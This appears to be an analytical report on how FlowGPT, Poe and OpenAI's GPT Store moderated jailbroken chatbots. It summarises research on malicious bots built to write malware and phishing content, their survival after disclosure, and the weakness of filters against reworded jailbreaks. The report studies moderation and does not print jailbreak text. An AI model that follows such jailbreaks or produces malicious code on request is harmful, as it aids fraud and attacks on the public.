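The technology news site TechCrunch reported in February 2024 that FlowGPT was struggling to moderate its apps. According to SiliconANGLE, the company replied that it was "proactively engaging with leading experts in the field of AI ethics". Those talks may have led to better rules, but the quoted statement doesn't show how many bots FlowGPT had taken down or how quickly it dealt with reports.

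User reports are a poor way to catch jailbroken bots, because someone who goes looking for one has little reason to report it. *Do No Harm?* (2026), a study of medical chatbots in OpenAI's store, found so little community feedback on many of the bots that it judged passive moderation inadequate for medicine, where a wrong answer can hurt a patient.

The "sensitive content" switch could only work if FlowGPT knew which bots were sensitive. In May 2024, three months after the TechCrunch report, Li and colleagues still found hundreds of sexual chatbots by searching for the NSFW label, and explicit avatars appeared in the search results. Li and colleagues don't mention the switch, so their findings show what FlowGPT had left up but not whether the switch worked. One image generator with more than a thousand conversations had "Jailbreak" in its name, so a keyword search would have found it. A few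 of the published chats contained sexual material about minors, on pages anyone could open.

### The warning of October 2023

Lin and colleagues told FlowGPT about the malicious bots in October 2023 and had received no reply by the time they submitted their paper. They also told Poe, which asked in November for the bots' names. In March 2024 they checked what was still available, including the paid services they had obtained and the underground advertisements for such services.

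| | Found in 2023 | Still available in March 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious bots on FlowGPT | 73 | 63 | 86% |
| Malicious bots on Poe | 125 | 87 | 70% |
| Paid services obtained | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Underground advertisements | 25 | 24 | 96% |

FlowGPT lost 10 of its 73 bots, and Poe lost 38. At Poe's rate, FlowGPT would have lost about 22. If each bot's loss were independent of the others, chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about once in a hundred times. The losses probably weren't independent, because 54 accounts had made the 73 FlowGPT bots, and one creator who left could take several bots along.

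Lin and colleagues say there is no clear evidence that their disclosure led to the removals, so the figures don't establish that Poe acted on the warning and FlowGPT ignored it. A creator may delete a bot after losing interest or when its jailbreak stops working. Poe may also lose more bots of every kind than FlowGPT does. The researchers didn't track a group of ordinary bots over the same months, so nobody can subtract normal turnover from these figures. Reporting a random half of the bots and comparing them with the rest would have been a better test, but it would have meant knowingly leaving dozens of malicious bots unreported.

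The 86% may also overstate how many bots were still dangerous. It counts pages that remained available, and the researchers don't report asking the bots for malware again. OpenAI's November 2023 update had defeated most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tried on it, so some of the 63 surviving bots may have stopped working. But the count leaves out new malicious bots and any that their creators reposted under another name.

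The researchers' tests are further evidence of weak enforcement. They used one registered account, stayed within the daily limits and deleted their chats after each session. From the 73 FlowGPT bots alone, they collected answers to nearly 10,000 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing pages. Deleting the chats may have hidden some of this from a human moderator, but FlowGPT's software had handled every message, and any checks it ran on users did not stop the account.

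Poe's usage policy explicitly prohibited illegal activities and security violations, but Poe left most of the bots up. The vendor of the paid service XXXGPT kept its demo on Poe from July 2023 until at least March 2024, several months after Poe had asked for names. Lin and colleagues don't say whether XXXGPT was on the list.

### The argument over open models

Lin and colleagues accuse FlowGPT of offering unrestricted access to uncensored models while it "failed to establish or enforce clear usage guidelines". The removal figures support the charge of poor enforcement. The claim that FlowGPT had no clear guidelines is harder to assess, since the site had Community Guidelines by early 2024. The researchers also complain, more narrowly, that FlowGPT let creators build bots on Pygmalion-13B without explicit rules for using it.

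That complaint may be fair, but it explains little about the 73 bots, because only two of them ran on Pygmalion. The other 71 ran on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI's policies already prohibited using its models for malicious code or fraud, so most of these bots broke a clear rule regardless of FlowGPT's own guidelines.

The company and its investors defended openness as the point of the site. Dang described the mission as building "a more open and creator-focused platform", and Coddy Johnson of Goodwater Capital argued that the biggest future for AI lay in open ecosystems. Pygmalion is good at role-play, including with morally dubious characters, and a novelist who wants a convincing villain may find a more restricted model useless. That is a reason to let creators choose their models, but FlowGPT could have kept Pygmalion available for fiction and still deleted a bot called FraudCode.

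Like FlowGPT, the model-sharing site Hugging Face was still developing its rules while it operated. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that Hugging Face introduced a content policy in August 2022 with fairly clear guidelines for comments and discussions, but left models and datasets to "public discussion", with no published principles for judging them. Hugging Face made major changes in June 2023, about five months after FlowGPT opened. By August 2023, its list of restricted content covered material that harms others, promotes discrimination, violates privacy or breaks any applicable law.

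Many social media companies still rely on general rules to cover AI-generated material, though they have had longer than FlowGPT to write their rules. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 social media platforms and found that 25 explicitly explain how their existing content rules apply to this material. The other 15 have rules that cover it without mentioning it. A site that hosts chatbots is harder to moderate than most of these platforms, because a bot's page can look harmless even if the bot produces prohibited material for visitors.

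### Who could have stopped a bot

The creators had the most direct control because they had written and published the jailbreaks and could remove them at any time. Appealing to their consciences would not have achieved much with those who advertised their bots as tools for fraud. But closing just 54 accounts would have removed all 73 bots, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

FlowGPT was in the best position to find the bots. The Indiana researchers found them using only the site's public search, and most of the 73 jailbreaks were publicly visible. FlowGPT also stored every creator's instructions, including the hidden ones, and knew how often people used each bot, so it could have started with the most popular.

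The owner of the backend model could act without FlowGPT's help, since it received the jailbreak with every request. Lin and colleagues published 182 jailbreaks collected from malicious bots and services, partly so that model owners could add them to their filters. These filters would catch creators who copy a known jailbreak word for word, but would be less effective against someone who rewrites the text.

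A change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) records that in November 2022, about two months before FlowGPT opened, the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. That made a site like FlowGPT much easier to build and made OpenAI more dependent on monitoring. The monitoring evidently missed a good deal, since most of the malicious bots on FlowGPT and Poe ran on OpenAI's models.

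A model's owner can also cut off access altogether. Under its *Usage policies*, OpenAI can do this if it reasonably believes it necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Cutting off FlowGPT would have disabled the malicious bots that used OpenAI's models, along with every résumé editor and homework helper that used them. That would have been a drastic way to stop a few dozen malicious bots on a site that hosted more than 100,000 applications.

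When OpenAI withdrew models in January 2024, it accidentally disabled the three paid services that depended on them. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites shut down. No one had to find and remove individual bots in either case. But no one can retire a downloadable model such as Pygmalion in the same way, so FlowGPT was the only company likely to act against the two bots that used Pygmalion.

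### Rule-breaking bots in OpenAI's own store

OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. Any paying ChatGPT user could write instructions for a custom chatbot, called a GPT, and list it there. OpenAI hosted these bots and owned the model behind them, so it could not blame another company for failing to act.

*GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, summarises a TechCrunch survey that found moderation problems in OpenAI's GPT Store. Some GPTs were advertised as able to jailbreak ChatGPT, and a few did get round OpenAI's safeguards. The second-ranked GPT in the writing category was advertised as making AI-written text undetectable, which may have broken a rule against helping students cheat. Others imitated trademarked characters without sign of permission, or real people such as Elon Musk without stating that they were unaffiliated.

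By the time the article appeared, the jailbreaks no longer worked, but the other problems were more persistent. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a public record of harm involving AI. Its entry on the store, *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024), treats the case as an incident in which harm had already happened, rather than a hazard. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) includes OpenAI's response that it had added a review system with human and automated checks. Political chatbots, which OpenAI's rules restricted, were still available when The Decoder updated its article on 24 March.

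*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examines 1,000 GPTs and gives examples that broke OpenAI's policies, including a gambling assistant called Slot Machine Scout. That bot should have been easy to find because its name described its purpose.

This evidence doesn't show which site was worse overall, because TechCrunch collected examples from both without measuring how common they were, and the Indiana researchers did not test the GPT Store. The examples differ in seriousness, though. Most from the GPT Store concern copyright, impersonation, cheating or politics, whereas dozens of bots on FlowGPT wrote malicious code when asked.

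OpenAI also has more ways to intervene on its own services than an outside host does. It says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it uses automated tools to check what people type into ChatGPT, what they upload and what the model answers. It usually responds to a violation by warning the user or blocking the answer. It can also stop people from sharing the chat, and in a small number of extreme cases it bans the account. Because these checks cover each conversation, they can catch a bot whose page shows no sign of a violation.

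### FlowGPT and Emochi in 2026

FlowGPT's owner, Kaon AI, says it now runs its models itself, which makes it responsible for filtering requests as the model owner as well as removing bots as the host. It is unclear from FlowGPT's promise of "uncensored" chat whether it would remove a bot that writes phishing emails.

Emochi seems to take a similar line. DreamGen's *Emochi AI Review* says the app's official position on NSFW material is creative freedom, and that users report inconsistent enforcement. It also says the library has more than 50,000 characters and is heavily weighted towards NSFW content. The review is weak evidence because it appears on DreamGen's blog and DreamGen has its own product to sell.

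"Inconsistent" is also ambiguous, since users may mean that Emochi blocks harmless romantic scenes, that it lets through things it claims to prohibit, or both. Complaints can't show how often harmful characters stay up. Measuring that would require repeating the Indiana researchers' tests and follow-up check on Emochi's characters, this time with a comparison group.
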